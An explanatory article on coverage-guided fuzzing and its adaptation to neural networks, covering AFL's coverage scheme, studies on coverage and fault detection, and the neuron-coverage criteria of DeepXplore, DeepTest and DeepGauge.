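# Fuzzing, Neuron Coverage and Activation Maximization: Searching for Inputs to Test and Understand Neural Networks

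## Fuzzing and code coverage in ordinary software

Fuzzing is a method of testing software in which a tool, the fuzzer, automatically runs a program on a very large number of generated or altered inputs and saves those that make it crash or otherwise misbehave. Most fuzzers in use today also record which parts of the program each input executes, and keep inputs that reach code no earlier input reached. From 2017, researchers adapted this method to neural networks by tracking activated neurons instead of executed code. A related technique, activation maximization, also searches for inputs to a network, but it is used to learn what a single internal unit responds to.

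### From random characters to a guided search

Barton Miller named fuzzing in 1988, in a class project at the University of Wisconsin. The project tested standard Unix utilities with random characters and random command-line options, and between 25 and 33 percent of the utilities crashed. A program failed if it crashed or hung and passed otherwise, so the testers did not need a description of what each utility should do. A rule that decides whether a program's behavior on an input is wrong is called a test oracle, and Miller's is simple enough to work for almost any program.

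Testers distinguish a failure, an input on which the program behaves wrongly, from a fault, the defect in the code that causes it. One fault can produce thousands of failures. In everyday speech "bug" can mean either, but in the studies below it mostly means a fault.

Fuzzing is now routine for widely used software. By January 7, 2025, Google's free OSS-Fuzz service had fuzzed 1,288 open-source projects (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025, *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing*). The service's public tracker held 72,660 issue reports.

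Miller's generator produced each input without using the results of earlier runs, whereas the fuzzers behind OSS-Fuzz use the result of each run to guide their search for new inputs.

1. The user supplies seeds, which are existing inputs such as a few small image files for an image viewer. They form a queue.
2. The fuzzer takes an input from the queue and makes altered copies of it.
3. It runs the program on each copy, while small pieces of recording code inside the program note which parts execute.
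4. If the program crashes, hangs or triggers an error report, the fuzzer saves the copy as a failure.
5. If the copy reached code that no earlier input had reached, the fuzzer adds it to the queue. It discards the rest and returns to step 2.

Step 5 is coverage guidance. Testers call fuzzers that use it "greybox" because they get limited information about the program's inner workings from the recording code, without analyzing the source.

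American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in November 2013, made the loop popular. AFL first alters each input in a fixed order. It flips between 1 and 32 bits at a time, adds and subtracts small numbers, and writes in values that often cause trouble, such as zero or the largest integer. AFL then stacks between 2 and 128 random alterations on one input. If a whole pass through the queue reaches nothing new, it cuts two inputs at arbitrary points and joins the pieces. A setting called the power schedule determines how many altered copies AFL makes of each queued input.

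None of this requires knowledge of the file format, but lacking that knowledge limits what the fuzzer can test. Many formats include a checksum, a number computed from the rest of the file, and a program that verifies it will reject nearly every altered copy before any interesting code runs. *Smart Greybox Fuzzing* (2018) describes a partial remedy for not knowing the format, in which users give AFL a dictionary of byte sequences that have meaning in the format and AFL inserts them into the files it generates. A dictionary doesn't help with checksums, because a checksum depends on the rest of the file.

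Crashes are also a coarse oracle, because a program written in C can write past the end of an array, corrupt its own memory and keep running. Sanitizers are compiler tools that catch some of these errors by inserting checks into the program and stopping it with a report when a check fails. The best known, AddressSanitizer, detects memory errors.

### How American Fuzzy Lop records coverage

A compiler divides a program into basic blocks, stretches of code that run from top to bottom without a jump. AFL records transitions from one block to the next. It gives every block a random number when the program is compiled, and it shares a 64-kilobyte array of counters with the running program. *Complementing Model Learning with Mutation-Based Fuzzing* (2016) reproduces the code that runs at each transition. In outline it is:

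```
index        = current XOR previous
count[index] = count[index] + 1
previous     = current, shifted right by one bit
```

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and writes a 1 wherever they differ. Shifting a number right by one bit halves it. *Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) gives an example in hexadecimal. When the program enters block 4000 and the stored previous value is 1000, AFL adds one to counter 5000 and stores 2000, half of 4000. If block 3000 comes next, AFL adds one to counter 1000, since 3000 XOR 2000 is 1000.

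The halving makes the index depend on the direction of the jump. In the reverse direction, from block 3000 to block 4000, the index is 4000 XOR 1800, which is 5800. Without the halving, both directions would use counter 7000, and every block that jumps back to itself would use counter zero.

The scheme is fast but loses a little information. The array has 65,536 entries and the block numbers are random, so two transitions can share a counter, and a new transition may then look like an old one. If a program's 10,000 transitions were assigned to counters uniformly at random, about 14 percent would share a counter.

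AFL also counts how many times a run takes each transition. According to *FairFuzz* (2017), an input achieves new coverage if it takes a transition that no earlier run took, or takes a known one a new number of times. To keep the queue from filling with near-duplicates, AFL sorts the counts into eight ranges: 1, 2, 3, 4 to 7, 8 to 15, 16 to 31, 32 to 127, and 128 or more. If earlier inputs ran a loop three times, AFL queues an input that runs it four times, but an increase from five to six doesn't count as new coverage because both fall in the same range.

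### A worked example: four bytes

For example, a program might read four bytes, each with 256 possible values, and compare them in turn with fixed values. It exits as soon as one of the first three differs, and it crashes if all four match.

A blind fuzzer draws all four bytes at random, so its chance of a crash on any one try is 1 in 256⁴, or 1 in 4,294,967,296. An event with probability *p* takes 1/*p* independent tries on average, so the blind search needs about 4.3 billion tries.

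When the fuzzer uses coverage, it keeps each input that gets another byte right, because that input reaches a new check. Suppose it always works on the newest kept input and replaces one randomly chosen byte with a random value. To pass the next check, it must choose the right position, a chance of 1 in 4, and the right value, a chance of 1 in 256. Each try therefore has a 1 in 1,024 chance of success, so the fuzzer needs 1,024 tries on average for each byte and 4 × 1,024 = 4,096 for all four. A try that spoils an earlier match wastes only that one run, because the kept input is still in the queue.

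The blind search needs about a million times as many tries as the guided one here, and the gap widens with length. For *n* bytes, the blind search needs 256ⁿ tries and the guided one needs 256 × *n*². At eight bytes, that is roughly 18 quintillion tries against 16,384. A real fuzzer would need more tries than these idealized figures because it divides its effort among many queued inputs and many kinds of alteration, but the number would still not grow exponentially with length.

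This depends on the program checking one byte at a time. If it compares the four bytes as a single 32-bit number, an input with three correct bytes takes the same path as an input with none, so the fuzzer has no reason to keep it. In *Learning Inputs in Greybox Fuzzing* (2018), AFL ran for 12 hours on a small function with five possible paths, one of which required a 32-bit input to equal 42 and two other inputs to meet some conditions. After about 311 million inputs, AFL had found only the other four paths. The paper's own method, which guides the search with a numerical score for each execution, found all five with 372 inputs. *ROSA* (2025) describes another solution, which is to rewrite long comparisons as a series of single-byte ones before fuzzing starts. The fuzzer can then find the correct bytes one at a time, as in the first example. Coverage guidance works when the fuzzer can reach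 a failure through steps like these, each requiring only a small change to an input it already has.

### Kinds of code coverage, and two uses for it

A coverage criterion lists what a set of tests should exercise and measures how much of it they have exercised. The table applies three common criteria for code to the program line "if *a* or *b*, send an alert".

| Criterion | What the tests must do | A smallest sufficient set |
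|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Execute every statement at least once | *a* true, *b* false |
| Branch coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | *a* true, *b* false; both false |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | In addition, show for each condition that it can change the outcome on its own | Both false; only *a* true; only *b* true |

If the programmer typed the wrong variable in place of *b*, the first two test sets could pass without revealing the mistake, because they never make *b* true. The third includes a test in which the decision's outcome depends on *b*. A decision with *n* conditions has 2ⁿ combinations of true and false, but MC/DC often requires only *n* + 1 tests, so ten conditions may need 11 tests instead of the 1,024 needed for exhaustive testing. Aviation regulators expect MC/DC for the most critical flight software.

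Even MC/DC leaves most input values untried. If a line divides by a number from the input, a single test with the number 5 fully covers that line, but the line still fails when the number is 0.

Testers use coverage in two ways. The first is to judge whether a test set is adequate. *A Brief Survey on Oracle-based Test Adequacy Metrics* (2022) describes an adequacy criterion as both a rule for when to stop testing and a grade for the tests, and it points out that tests can reach 100 percent coverage without checking any results. The second, used in AFL, is to choose which inputs to alter further. For this, a fuzzer only has to detect whether an input produced new coverage, not calculate the percentage covered.

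Grading test sets by coverage works only if sets with higher coverage find more faults. Guiding the search by coverage requires only that inputs which reach new code make better starting points than inputs which do not. In the four-byte program, the second condition holds perfectly, but a test set that passes the first three checks covers nearly all the code without finding a fault.

### Does coverage go along with finding bugs?

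A test cannot expose a fault in code it never runs, but it can run faulty code without exposing the fault. In *Systematic Assessment of Fuzzers using Mutation Analysis*, Görz, Mathis and colleagues (2022) measured how often fuzzers detect the faults they reach. They made 141,278 small alterations to the code of seven programs. A copy of a program with such a deliberately inserted defect is called a mutant, and a test set kills the mutant if it detects the defect. The best of four fuzzers, AFL++ (a maintained successor of AFL), executed the altered code in 30.9 percent of the mutants and killed 28.3 percent of those, or 8.8 percent of the total. With AddressSanitizer switched on, detection rose to 34.2 percent of the mutants reached and 9.1 percent of all mutants. No test could kill some of the remaining mutants, because the alteration leaves the program's behavior unchanged. But most of the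 undetected mutants that the team inspected by hand did behave differently from the original, without crashing.

The best-known study of whether coverage measures the quality of a test set is *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (2014), by Laura Inozemtseva and Reid Holmes. *Assessing Exception Handling Testing Practices in Open-Source Libraries* (2021) lists it among the first large studies of the question. Inozemtseva and Holmes built 31,000 test sets by randomly selecting from the existing tests of five large Java programs. For each set, they measured statement coverage, branch coverage and modified condition coverage, which is related to MC/DC, and counted the mutants it killed.

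Larger test sets killed more mutants and also covered more code, so Inozemtseva and Holmes compared sets of equal size. Much of the correlation between coverage and mutants killed then disappeared. Coverage correlated moderately with the share of all mutants killed, and only weakly with the share killed among the mutants that the tests had reached. Stricter kinds of coverage correlated no more strongly with mutants killed, and the three coverage measures had correlations above 0.9 with one another.

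Yiqun Chen, Rahul Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, objected to holding test set size fixed. Doing so treats size as a confounder, an outside factor that drives both coverage and fault detection. They argued that size is neither a confounder nor something an experimenter should set by hand, because a tester working toward a criterion adds tests until the set satisfies it, and the size of the set results from that work. Grouping random test sets by size compares sets that no one following the criterion would have built. It also narrows the spread of coverage values within each group, which by itself tends to lower a correlation.

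The correlation is still weak, but the objection separates two questions that are easy to confuse. Inozemtseva and Holmes asked whether coverage adds information once the number of tests is known, and found that it adds rather little. Whether a tester who pursues coverage finds more faults is a different question, and the answer should take into account the extra tests that result.

A recent replication suggests that the result also depends on who writes the tests. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, had 11 language models write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known real bugs. The number of tests had almost no correlation (about 0.03) with the share of mutants killed. Among test sets by the same model, the correlation between coverage and the detection of real bugs was typically below 0.2. Across models, average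 branch coverage correlated at 0.82 with the average share of mutants killed, and at 0.78 when every set was cut to ten tests, although these figures rest on only 13 data points. Coverage was a fair way to tell which models wrote strong tests, but a poor way to choose between two test sets from the same model. It became unreliable when the models had to write their tests from the buggy version of the code.

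In such cases the oracle is often the problem. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes triggering a fault from detecting it. A test triggers a fault if it makes the faulty program give a different output from the correct one, and detects the fault if it also flags that output as wrong. On 6,066 faults in code written by language models, test sets built for maximum statement coverage triggered 32.9 percent and those built for branch coverage triggered 38.9 percent, but they detected only between 1 and 2 percent. The rates for ordinary faults would be higher, because the team discarded faults that almost any test reveals and kept only the hardest one per task. The gap between triggering and detecting is more informative than the rates themselves, and increasing coverage would not close it.

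Fuzzers are a somewhat different case, because they generate millions of inputs and nearly always share the same simple oracle. In *On the Reliability of Coverage-Based Fuzzer Benchmarking*, Marcel Böhme, László Szekeres and Jonathan Metzman (2022) ran ten fuzzers on 24 programs for 23 hours each. Coverage correlated very strongly with the number of bugs found. But ranking the fuzzers by coverage did not agree well with ranking them by bugs, and the fuzzer with the most coverage was not reliably the one that found the most bugs. Both findings can hold because a large difference in coverage usually comes with a difference in bugs, while fuzzers with similar coverage, as the leading ones mostly have, can easily fall in a different order when ranked by bugs.

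Other studies have measured both higher and lower correlations. *FOX* (2024) reports a correlation of 0.88 between transitions covered and distinct crashes on one PDF program, across several fuzzers and ten 24-hour runs. *UNIFUZZ* (2020), which compared fuzzers on a range of programs, found that most correlations between bugs and lines covered were below 0.60.

Even a ranking of fuzzers by coverage alone can change with the seeds they start from. Wolff, Böhme and Roychoudhury (2022), in *Explainable Fuzzer Evaluation*, ran four fuzzers on one program and changed only where the seeds came from. A run of AFL had an 85 percent chance of covering more than a run of LibFuzzer when LibFuzzer had generated the seeds, but less than a 1 percent chance when the seeds came from AFL. This is probably because a fuzzer gains little from seeds that already contain what it would have found.

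A bug in the program being tested can also inflate coverage. In one test in *FirmReBugger* (2026), a benchmark for fuzzers of device firmware, a fuzzer triggered a memory bug that let it redirect the program to otherwise unreachable code. More than 35 percent of the measured coverage disappeared when the researchers fixed the bug.

Records from everyday use loosely agree with the experiments. Shirai and colleagues compared OSS-Fuzz sessions that found a bug with sessions that did not. Coverage had risen in 51.6 percent of the sessions that found a bug and in 20.6 percent of the others. But it had also fallen more often in the sessions that found a bug, at 27.9 percent against 18.4 percent. The projects were under development throughout, and new code can both lower coverage and introduce bugs, so part of the association probably reflects changes in the software rather than the progress of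 the search.

*Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) recommends judging fuzzers first by the bugs they find and only second by coverage. According to the paper, there is no fundamental reason why more coverage must mean finding more bugs, but the general success of coverage-guided fuzzers over blind ones implies a strong link. That success is the best evidence for using coverage to guide fuzzing, whether or not coverage is a good measure of a finished test set's quality.

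### Basic terms for neural networks

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness values of an image, into an answer by passing them through a series of layers made up of neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the sum. The result is the neuron's activation for that input, and it goes on to the next layer.

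A common choice for the function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and replaces negative ones with zero:

activation = max(0, *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

With weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, the inputs 1 and 0.5 give a sum of 1 and an activation of 1. The inputs 0.2 and 1 give a sum of −1.1, so the activation is 0.

A neural network gets its weights from training rather than from a programmer. Training computes the gradient of the network's error, which is the list of rates at which the error changes as each weight changes slightly. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many times. The same calculation can be applied to the input while the weights stay fixed. The gradient then shows which pixels to brighten or darken, and by what relative amounts, to raise a chosen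 output or the activation of a chosen neuron. A fuzzer has no such gradient to follow when a program compares a 32-bit number with a constant.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network's answer wrong. Gradients make such inputs easy to find, because tiny changes add up. If an attacker moves each of *n* input numbers by a small amount ε in the direction the gradient indicates, the output changes by roughly ε(|*g*₁| + … + |*g*ₙ|), where the *g*s are the entries of the gradient. A color image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. With ε = 0.01 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and gradient entries that average 0.01 in size, the output changes by about 15, while the change to the image is barely visible.

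Code coverage does little to help find failures like these, because a network runs almost the same instructions whatever the input. A single image can cover nearly all of its code, so testers who wanted a coverage signal had to look for one in the network's activations.

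## Neuron coverage and the first tool built on it

In October 2017, Pei, Cao and colleagues from Columbia and Lehigh universities proposed such a signal in *DeepXplore*. They called it neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that a set of test inputs activates. Their tool, also called DeepXplore, looks for inputs that activate new neurons and make similar networks give different answers.

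### How to compute neuron coverage

Let *N* be the set of neurons in the network, *T* the set of test inputs, out(*n*, *x*) the activation of neuron *n* on input *x*, and *t* a threshold that the tester chooses. Neuron coverage is then:

NCov(*T*) = (number of neurons *n* in *N* with out(*n*, *x*) > *t* for at least one *x* in *T*) / (number of neurons in *N*)

One input is enough to cover a neuron, and later inputs that activate the same neuron don't raise coverage. The formula printed in *DeepXplore* requires the activation to exceed the threshold on every test input, but this must be a mistake, since extra tests could then lower coverage but never raise it. The text beside the formula means "at least one" input, as does the definition in *RobOT* (2021), a later paper on testing networks.

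Layers can produce numbers in different ranges, so a single threshold would treat them unequally. Pei and colleagues therefore rescale the activations in each layer, separately for each input:

scaled activation = (activation − lowest in the layer) / (highest in the layer − lowest in the layer)

The least active neuron in a layer always gets 0 and the most active always gets 1. The table applies this to two test inputs, A and B, in an invented network with two layers of three neurons each.

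| Neuron | Activation on A | Scaled | Activation on B | Scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (first layer) | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 (first layer) | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 (first layer) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 4 (second layer) | 1 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| 5 (second layer) | 1.4 | 0.1 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 (second layer) | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 |

With a threshold of 0.2, input A covers neurons 2, 3 and 6, so its coverage is 3/6 (50 percent). Input B adds neurons 1 and 4, so the two inputs together cover 5/6 (83 percent). With a threshold of 0.75, A covers only neurons 3 and 6 (33 percent), and the two inputs together cover 4/6 (67 percent).

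Scaling makes a neuron's coverage depend on the other neurons in its layer. Neuron 2 has an activation of 2 on input A and passes the lower threshold. If neuron 3 had an activation of 16 instead of 4, neuron 2 would have a scaled value of 2/16 = 0.125 and would no longer pass, even though its own activation was the same. Neuron 5 also has an activation of 2, on input B, but its scaled value is 0 because the other two neurons in its layer are more active.

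In *DeepGauge*, Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018) criticized the scaling for this reason. A scaled value of 0.3 can represent a strong response on one input and a weak one on another. They also objected to using one threshold for all neurons, because neurons differ widely in their usual activations, and a neuron whose activations are always small may never exceed the threshold. They instead measured each neuron's range of activations on the training data and based several finer criteria on it.

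The definition also leaves open what counts as one neuron. Most image networks contain convolutional layers, which slide a small set of weights across the image and compute an activation at every position, producing a grid of activations. A common choice is to treat the grid as a single neuron and average it. But if a neuron has an activation of 5 at one position in a 10-by-10 grid and 0 elsewhere, its average is 0.05, so averaging can hide a strong response to a small object. Pei and colleagues list 1,560 neurons for a steering network based on Nvidia's DAVE-2 design. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) lists 82,669 for a network of the same design, probably because it counts each position separately. Coverage percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare, even at the same threshold.

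### The argument from code coverage

Pei and colleagues based the measure on a comparison between program statements and neurons. A statement transforms the results of earlier statements and passes them on, and a neuron does the same with the outputs of earlier neurons. Networks have no explicit branches, but a neuron's influence on later layers shrinks as its activation falls, and a neuron with zero activation has none. An inactive neuron is therefore somewhat like a statement that the program skipped.

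They illustrated the risk of low coverage with a program that misbehaves only on one particular 32-bit value. They compared it to a network that sorts pictures into cars and faces, in which some neurons respond to noses and others to the color red. If the network mistakes a clown's red-nosed face for a car, ordinary tests will probably miss the error, because they include few pictures of clowns.

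The example doesn't quite fit neuron coverage, which counts neurons one at a time. An image of an ordinary face and another of a red car would cover "nose" and "red" without either image activating both neurons. Pei and colleagues also noted that testers can't always match a neuron to a recognizable property such as "nose".

DeepXplore also compared neuron coverage with code coverage. For each of 15 networks, it measured the line coverage of the Python code and the neuron coverage, at a threshold of 0.75, of ten random test inputs. The ten inputs always covered 100 percent of the code, but only 0.3 to 33.1 percent of the neurons. The full 10,000-image test set of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, covered 57.7, 76.4 and 83.6 percent of the neurons in three networks that classify digits. This confirms that code coverage can't distinguish between test sets for a network. Neuron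 coverage can, but so can any quantity that varies from one test set to another, so the comparison doesn't show that neuron coverage is a good guide to faults.

A second experiment tested whether activated neurons reflect what an input contains. Pei and colleagues ran pairs of MNIST images through LeNet-5, a digit classifier with 268 neurons. Each image activated about 84 of them. On average, two images of the same digit had 74.2 activated neurons in common, and two images of different digits had 45.9. They concluded that neuron coverage estimates how many of the network's learned rules a test set exercises. The result shows that activations depend on the class of the input. But the network could misclassify an unusual 4 that activates the same neurons as an ordinary one, and the experiment provides no evidence about such cases.

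### Several networks as each other's oracle

A classifier that gives a wrong answer doesn't crash, so DeepXplore needs a different oracle from Miller's. It uses differential testing, which software testers had already applied to C compilers and PDF viewers. The tester gives the same input to several programs meant to do the same job and investigates any disagreement. If one steering network turns left and the others turn right, at least one is probably wrong, and nobody has to label the input by hand to find this out.

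The method needs at least two networks for the same task, and it can't detect a mistake that all of them share. Pei and colleagues acknowledged both limits but considered shared mistakes unlikely, since developers mostly build and train their networks independently. Their own test networks were only partly independent, because the three for each task differed in design but learned from essentially the same data.

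Later evidence from language models suggests that shared mistakes can be common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The rate was substantial and higher for more accurate models. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. These models answer multiple-choice questions and probably share much of their training data, so the figures don't transfer directly to small image classifiers, but they do undermine the general argument that models developed separately rarely make the same mistakes.

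Disagreement is still useful as a warning. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), which describes a method for comparing language models on a particular application, treats disagreement as strong evidence that something needs checking and agreement as weak evidence of correctness. Its developers discovered their first wrongly accepted translation when a cheaper model they were trying out gave a different result. Researchers also still use disagreement as an oracle for image classifiers, as in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (2026).

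### The search and its objective

DeepXplore changes an input by gradient ascent, repeatedly moving it a small step in the direction that raises a chosen score.

1. DeepXplore takes a seed to which all the networks assign the same class *c*, such as "car".
2. It picks one network at random, network *j*, whose answer it will try to change.
3. It picks a neuron *n* that no saved input has covered yet, and computes the gradient of the score with respect to the input.
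4. It adjusts the gradient to satisfy the constraints that keep the input realistic, multiplies it by a step size *s*, and adds the result to the input.
5. If the networks now disagree, it saves the input, updates its record of covered neurons and moves to the next seed. Otherwise it returns to step 3.

DeepXplore stops when its saved inputs reach the coverage the user asked for. AFL puts saved inputs back in its queue and alters them again, but DeepXplore doesn't. DeepXplore also uses coverage to choose the direction of each change, whereas AFL makes a random change and checks coverage afterwards.

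The score combines the two aims:

obj(*x*) = Σ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ · *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ · *f*ₙ(*x*)

Here *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] is the probability that network *k* assigns to the original class *c*, and the sum runs over every network except *j*. The first term favors inputs that the other networks still classify as *c*. The second favors inputs for which network *j* gives *c* a lower probability, and a larger λ₁ gives this term more weight relative to the first. The third term is the activation of the chosen neuron, weighted by λ₂. With only the third term, the search would be a form of activation maximization.

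For example, suppose three networks each give "car" a probability of 0.9, the chosen neuron has an activation of 0, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.1. The score is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 + 0 = 0.9. If a change lowers the first two probabilities to 0.8 and the third to 0.3, and raises the activation to 2, the score becomes 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.3 + 0.2 = 1.5. But raising the activation to 10 without changing the probabilities would give a score of 1.9. Activations can often exceed 1, unlike probabilities, so a large λ₂ may lead the search to raise the activation instead of making the networks disagree.

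The coverage term also has a weakness with ReLU neurons. If a neuron's weighted sum is well below zero, its activation stays at 0 when the input changes slightly. Its gradient is then zero, so the term can't guide the search until some other change happens to bring the neuron close to activation. This resembles the fuzzer's difficulty with a 32-bit comparison, where it also can't detect partial progress.

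Constraints keep the results plausible. For images, Pei and colleagues allowed three kinds of change: a uniform change in brightness, a single rectangle covering part of the picture, and several tiny black patches that imitate dirt on the lens. For Android apps, DeepXplore may add entries to the manifest, the file that declares an app's permissions and components, but may not remove entries or change the code. For PDF files, it follows rules from earlier work on how an attacker can change each property of a file.

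These constraints permit visible changes, whereas most methods for making adversarial examples allow only tiny ones. But the brightness constraint reduces the search to one variable, the brightness of the whole image. DeepXplore averages the gradient over all the pixels, then brightens or darkens the whole image by one step, depending on the sign of the average. Pei and colleagues used only this constraint in all their image experiments, except for some sample pictures.

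### What the experiments found

Pei and colleagues tested three networks on each of five datasets, with 132,057 neurons in total. For each network, they started from 2,000 seed inputs and counted the inputs on which the networks disagreed. The last column of the table gives the average time to find the first such input across all the settings they tried on a laptop.

| Task | Neurons per network | Disagreements found per network | Seconds to the first one |
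|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 52 to 268 | 827 to 1,968 | 0.17 to 0.65 |
| General photographs (ImageNet) | 14,888 to 94,059 | 1,969 to 1,996 | 1.06 to 9.3 |
| Steering from road images | 844 to 1,560 | 1,720 to 1,930 | 0.5 to 0.74 |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 402 to 802 | 789 to 1,253 | 0.05 to 0.25 |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 102 to 402 | 2,000 | 5.8 to 7.65 |

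The abstract gives an average of less than one second per failure for all the networks, which is shorter than the table's times for photographs and Android apps. The first failure from a seed is harder to find than later ones, which may explain part of the difference.

In the best-known example, a steering network correctly turned left on a road image but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker copy. Pei and colleagues counted every disagreement between networks as an erroneous behavior. Most of the disagreements probably are errors, since the seeds were ordinary inputs and at least one network must be wrong whenever the input has a single correct answer. However, a single underlying fault in a network could cause hundreds of these failures.

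The search can also find disagreements between nearly identical networks. Pei and colleagues made near-copies of LeNet-1, the smallest digit classifier, and counted how many steps DeepXplore took to find an input on which each copy and the original disagreed. When the training sets differed by 100 images out of 60,000, it took 616 steps on average. When each convolutional layer had one filter more or less, it took about 70. It failed to find a disagreement within the limit of 1,000 steps only when the training sets differed by a single image. A disagreement therefore shows that the boundaries between classes differ slightly between the two networks, as they do between almost any two networks.

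Pei and colleagues measured what coverage contributes by running DeepXplore on MNIST with λ₂ set to 1 and with λ₂ set to 0, which removes the coverage term. They repeated the comparison three times, with 2,000 seeds each.

| Run | Neuron coverage, without → with the term | Disagreements | Average distance from the seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.4% → 70.6% | 871 → 776 | 237.9 → 283.3 |
| 2 | 66.7% → 67.8% | 789 → 680 | 194.6 → 253.2 |
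| 3 | 68.9% → 70.2% | 734 → 658 | 170.8 → 182.7 |

The term raised coverage by just over one percentage point and cut the number of disagreements by 10 to 14 percent. Pei and colleagues still considered it a success because the inputs became more diverse. They argued that simply counting disagreements favors tools that produce many small variations on one failure.

The argument is reasonable, but DeepXplore's measure of diversity doesn't test it well. The measure adds up the differences in pixel values between each new image and its seed, which shows how far an image moved but not how much the new images differ from one another. If all pixels change by the same amount, as they do under the brightness constraint, a greater distance only means a stronger brightening or darkening. No one counted the separate weaknesses behind the disagreements, so the experiment can't show whether the coverage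 term helped find more faults.

DeepXplore raised neuron coverage when that was the goal. With equal numbers of tests, it covered on average 34.4 percent more neurons than random test images and 33.2 percent more than adversarial examples. It reached full coverage in 7 to 196 seconds, from 6 to 35 seeds. For the three image tasks, these figures leave out the fully connected layers, where every neuron receives input from the whole previous layer, because some neurons there were very hard to activate. Neuron coverage is a weak rule for when to stop testing, because so few seeds are enough to reach full coverage, and a digit classifier can get there in under ten seconds.

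Pei and colleagues also retrained three digit classifiers with the new inputs. They added 100 of these inputs to the training data, labeled each by majority vote among the networks, and trained for five more passes through the data. Average accuracy improved by 1 to 3 percent more than with 100 random images or 100 adversarial examples. The classifiers already got more than 98 percent of the ordinary test set right, so none of them could have gained 3 points on it.

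Majority labels can also be wrong when networks share mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. 98.4 percent of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

Pei and colleagues also used DeepXplore to trace errors back to mislabeled training data. They trained one LeNet-5 on clean data and another on data in which 30 percent of the 9s were labeled 1. They then generated images that the clean network classified as 9 and the other as 1, and looked for the most similar images in the training set. This identified 95.6 percent of the mislabeled images. The result is good evidence for differential testing when a trustworthy second network is available, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of neuron coverage.

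### DeepTest: driving images and a single network

Two members of the team soon extended the approach to self-driving cars. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) tested three networks that had placed well in a public competition to predict steering angles from camera images. It altered the images to imitate real conditions, including rain, fog, blur, changes in brightness and small rotations. It counted a neuron as covered when its scaled activation exceeded 0.2.

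DeepTest is closer to AFL than DeepXplore is, because it uses coverage guidance in the ordinary sense. It applies two random transformations to an image and, if the result activates new neurons, keeps that image for further alteration and tries the same transformations again. Starting from 100 seed images, the guided search covered 88 percent of the neurons in one network with 254 images, compared with 75 percent for 7,000 images that each had one transformation.

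It also needs only one network, because its oracle is a metamorphic relation, a rule about how outputs on related inputs should compare. Fog shouldn't change the correct steering angle much, so the human driver's angle for the original image still applies to the foggy copy. DeepTest accepts a prediction if

(human angle − predicted angle)² ≤ λ · (mean squared error on the original images)

and reports a failure otherwise. The tolerance λ has a large effect on the count. For one group of simple transformations, the number of reported failures fell from 23,391 at λ = 1 to 3 at λ = 10.

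With λ = 5, Tian and colleagues reported 6,339 failures, 130 of which they judged to be false alarms after looking at the images. Fog produced 4,448 of the failures, nearly all in one network, while the coverage-guided search produced 820. Most of the failures came from applying a realistic transformation and checking the result, without using coverage. Retraining one network with rainy and foggy images cut its mean squared error from 0.18 to 0.10 in fog and from 0.13 to 0.07 in rain. Those images were a random sample, so the improvement doesn't support coverage guidance either.

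Tian and colleagues also tested whether neuron coverage changes with a network's behavior, by correlating each image's coverage with the predicted steering angle. The correlation was 0.78 for one network but −0.10 and −0.11 for the other two. They took all three as evidence that it does, because each was statistically significant, but with many images even a very weak correlation can be significant.

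Later studies questioned these early results. Ma and colleagues added adversarial examples to ordinary test sets and found that neuron coverage stayed almost the same at all four thresholds they tried, even though the added images caused wrong answers. Harel-Canada and colleagues raised neuron coverage while generating tests, and only 2 of their 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and the number of defects detected.

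## Finer coverage criteria and the properties they should have

Neuron coverage records only whether each neuron has passed a threshold at least once, so a few inputs can satisfy it. From 2018, researchers proposed criteria that are harder to satisfy. Most are structural criteria, which count individual neurons, groups of neurons or the connections between them. Surprise coverage instead measures how well the tests cover a range of distances from the training data.

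### Parts of a single neuron's range

In DeepGauge, Ma and colleagues based three criteria on each neuron's training range, which runs from its lowest to its highest activation on the training data. For a network with |*N*| neurons, the definitions are:

- For *k*-multisection neuron coverage, the tester divides each neuron's training range into *k* equal sections. Coverage is the number of sections that at least one test reaches, added up over all neurons and divided by *k* × |*N*|.
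- Neuron boundary coverage concerns activations outside the training range. Each neuron has one region below its lowest training activation and another above its highest. Coverage is the number of these regions that the tests reach, divided by 2 × |*N*|.
- Strong neuron activation coverage uses only the upper regions. It is the number of neurons that some test pushes above their highest training activation, divided by |*N*|.

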